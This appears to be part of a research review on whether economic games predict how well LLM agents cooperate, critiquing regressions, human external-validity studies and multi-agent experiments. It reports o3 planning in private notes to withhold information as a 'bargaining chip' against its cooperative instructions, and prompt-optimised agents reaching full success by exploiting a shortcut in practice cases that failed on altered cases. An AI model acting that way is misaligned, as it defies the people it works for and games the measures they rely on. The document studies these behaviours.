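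Counting signs ignores the size of the effects, but adding the effects up gives no better result. The sums predict that a model one standard deviation more cooperative in all four games will write reports that score 0.01 higher on accuracy, 0.02 lower on quality and 0.72 lower on completeness. Cooperativeness seems unlikely to lower completeness by most of the scale, which is a reason not to take the individual coefficients at face value.

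The two common-pool games differ only in the punishment step, yet they have the largest coefficients for quality, with opposite signs. These coefficients may be misleading, because models that take a lot in one game probably take a lot in the other, and a regression separates the effects of such similar measures poorly. If a model takes one standard deviation more in both games, its predicted quality rises by only 0.651 − 0.520 = 0.131.

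Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast between these games as "institutional sensitivity", meaning that models differ in how they respond to the possibility of punishment. But if two models take the same amount in the plain game and one takes more in the sanctions game, punishment restrained that one less. According to the coefficients in the table, that model writes more accurate and more complete reports.

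In O-ring, a worker contributes to its team by withdrawing units, and withdrawing nothing is the study's Nash reference point. O-ring is the only game whose three coefficients have the same sign, and models that withdraw more write worse reports by every measure. Kumar and colleagues, however, describe low withdrawal as "resource conservation" and conclude that models that "withdraw from joint processes" do worse.

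The group optimum is 6, so withdrawing more moves a model toward the optimum if it is below 6 and away from it if it is above. One coefficient for the whole range can't distinguish these cases. If most models withdraw more than 6, the result may mean that wasteful models write worse reports, but if most withdraw less, the models closer to "strategic individualism" write better ones. The cause may also be unrelated to cooperation. A model that answers 10 in every game has probably not understood O-ring, and a model with poor understanding is likely to write poor reports too.

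### How firm the associations are

Kumar and colleagues anticipated the objection that some models might simply be good at everything. Their regression controls for performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics, for model size, and for whether the model is a thinking model. The game scores still predict the ratings.

Their main method estimates the game dispositions and the regression together, so the report ratings can influence the estimates of how a model behaves in games. As a check, they estimated the dispositions from the games alone and then related them to the ratings. All 18 coefficients kept their signs, though three gained or lost credibility. Some effects shrank considerably. The link between the sanctions game and quality fell by half, and its link with completeness fell by more than 60%. The share of variation in quality that the regression explains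 fell from 53% to 41%.

The paper reports a "predictive association" and does not claim that cooperativeness causes better reports. An association would be enough for choosing a model if it also held for models outside the study. The percentages above measure how well the regression fits the models used to estimate it. A stricter test would predict each model's reports using a regression fitted only to the other models.

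That test matters because the study has many runs but only 41 models, many of them closely related. A model's game scores are the same in every run, so evidence about what the scores predict comes only from differences between models. The regression has eleven predictors that describe the model (six game scores and five controls), so there are fewer than four models per predictor.

The regression also appears to overstate its precision. A model's reports may be better or worse than its scores predict for some unrelated reason, such as how reliably it uses tools. That advantage or handicap would appear in all of its runs. Researchers usually allow for this with a random term for each model, but the published formula has none, so it counts about 85 conditions per model as independent evidence. If only a tenth of the unexplained variation came from lasting differences between models, the correct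 intervals for the game scores would be roughly

√(1 + 84 × 0.1) ≈ 3

times as wide. All three weakest-link intervals would then include zero, while those for O-ring would not.

The earlier analysis of 34 models, which did not control for mathematics, suggests that this is a real problem. It linked effort in weakest-link to better reports on all three measures (+0.048 for accuracy, +0.091 for quality and +0.150 for completeness). With more models and runs, the figures for quality and completeness became negative, and the old and new intervals do not overlap. The completeness coefficient for the sanctions game went from −0.578 to +0.311, while the O-ring coefficients were negative in both analyses. In the earlier analysis, six of the twelve clear coefficients favoured cooperation and three went against it. The abstract still says that models that "effectively coordinate in games" write better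 reports across the three outcomes, which fits the old weakest-link results but not the new ones.

If the games measured a general disposition, it might also show in the agents' discussions. Kumar and colleagues counted 109 cooperative and 98 self-interested terms in team members' messages to each other. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, a model's distance score did not significantly predict its use of any category of terms. They caution that word counts can miss subtler differences. Self-interested terms were also rare, at about one in 4,500 words, which left little variation to predict.

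### What games predict about people

Even in people, consistent play across games does not necessarily carry over to behaviour outside them. For *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) invited 363 people to a London laboratory on three days of the same week. On one day, they played seven games, including a public goods game and dictator games. On the last day, each left the laboratory with £30 in cash and met a research assistant who asked for a favour or a donation. They did not know that the request was part of the experiment.

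Most people helped, with 88% carrying boxes to the basement and 70% lending their phone. Donation rates were 58% for a children's charity, 50% for the laboratory's own research fund and 33% for an environmental charity. Only one of 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour outside them was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Yet two thirds of the correlations between choices in different games were significant, and most of those were positive.

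Each person faced only one of the five situations, so each situation had between 44 and 73 people, too few to detect a weak link reliably. The review of earlier studies in the published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), therefore adds useful evidence. *Variability in repeated economic games* (Safra, Lettinga and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average correlation with field behaviour was 0.14 in that review and 0.03 in the London experiment.

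One possible reason is that people's play varies from day to day. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* cites correlations of 0.57 to 0.63 between the same people's choices six weeks apart, and of 0.36 after 124 days, and describes this stability as too low for assessing individuals. Safra and colleagues had 275 people play trust games every other day for three weeks and also found their play unstable. This explanation hardly applies to language models, because a researcher can run the same model 50 times and get a precise average. If that average predicts teamwork badly, the more likely reason is that the game and the work require different things.

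Games that resemble everyday life may predict cooperation better. According to *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, anonymous games had shown little correspondence with real cooperation in small-scale societies. The researchers instead had people share resources with others they knew, as they do in their camps, and their play matched their cooperation outside the games. An equivalent game for AI agents would have them exchange what a team needs, such as information.

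### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports a test of this kind. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to complete a task. For 20 rounds, they could request pieces from each other, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished tasks immediately completed about 204 tasks.

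A distance score would be useless here. If the others' behaviour doesn't depend on what an agent sends, the agent earns the same whether it shares or not, so everyone sharing and everyone refusing are both Nash equilibria. Under the goal in the prompt, sharing is the best response and leads to the group optimum, so there is no conflict to measure, even though most of the agents failed.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. A program either made all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit their work, or answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the share of the 204 tasks completed by each of six of the eight models.

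| Model | Normal rules | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered others well but was bad at getting what it needed. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite problem. In 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes. The rules didn't call for bargaining, and refusing to share information didn't directly increase an agent's own revenue. Perhaps o3 expected to get something in return for what it shared.

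Yadav and colleagues attribute the failures of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly to unwillingness. This explanation is less convincing for o3-mini, which sent useful answers to 95% of requests under the normal rules. Its output fell by two thirds when the program began asking for everything every round, and it may have been unable to handle so many requests.

Small changes helped a lot. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for every piece sent almost tripled o3's output, which suggests o3 could share when given an incentive. But GPT-5-mini gained more from three plain instructions (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit when ready) than from the bonus, so it may have failed partly because it was unclear what "cooperate" meant in this setting. The eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

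### Success without helping

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game in which an agent does have to give something up to help its teammate. Two agents each choose from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, that agent pays a fee and gives up a reward for work of its own. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

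One experiment used a scripted partner, so that the agent's help guaranteed success. An agent that helped received its share of a team reward of 1, minus a fee, and an agent that refused received 0.35. A selfish agent should help only if its share is greater than 0.35 plus the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping reduced its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

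By that test, Fable 5 looks like a committed cooperator. In the full game, however, where its partner was another agent, it bought information 56% of the time when the fee was zero, 6% at 0.15, and never at 0.40. The team did not succeed at any fee. Doubts about the partner might explain the difference between the two experiments, but anyone predicting one result from the other would have been badly wrong.

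Malenfant also used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions. With the new instructions, the success rate of teams of Muse Spark 1.1 agents rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which an agent paid to help fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the practice cases, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without help. Malenfant then changed the cases but kept the instructions. The teams succeeded 12.5% of the time when the unsafe option no longer depended on the values, and never when it was always the option with the lowest value.
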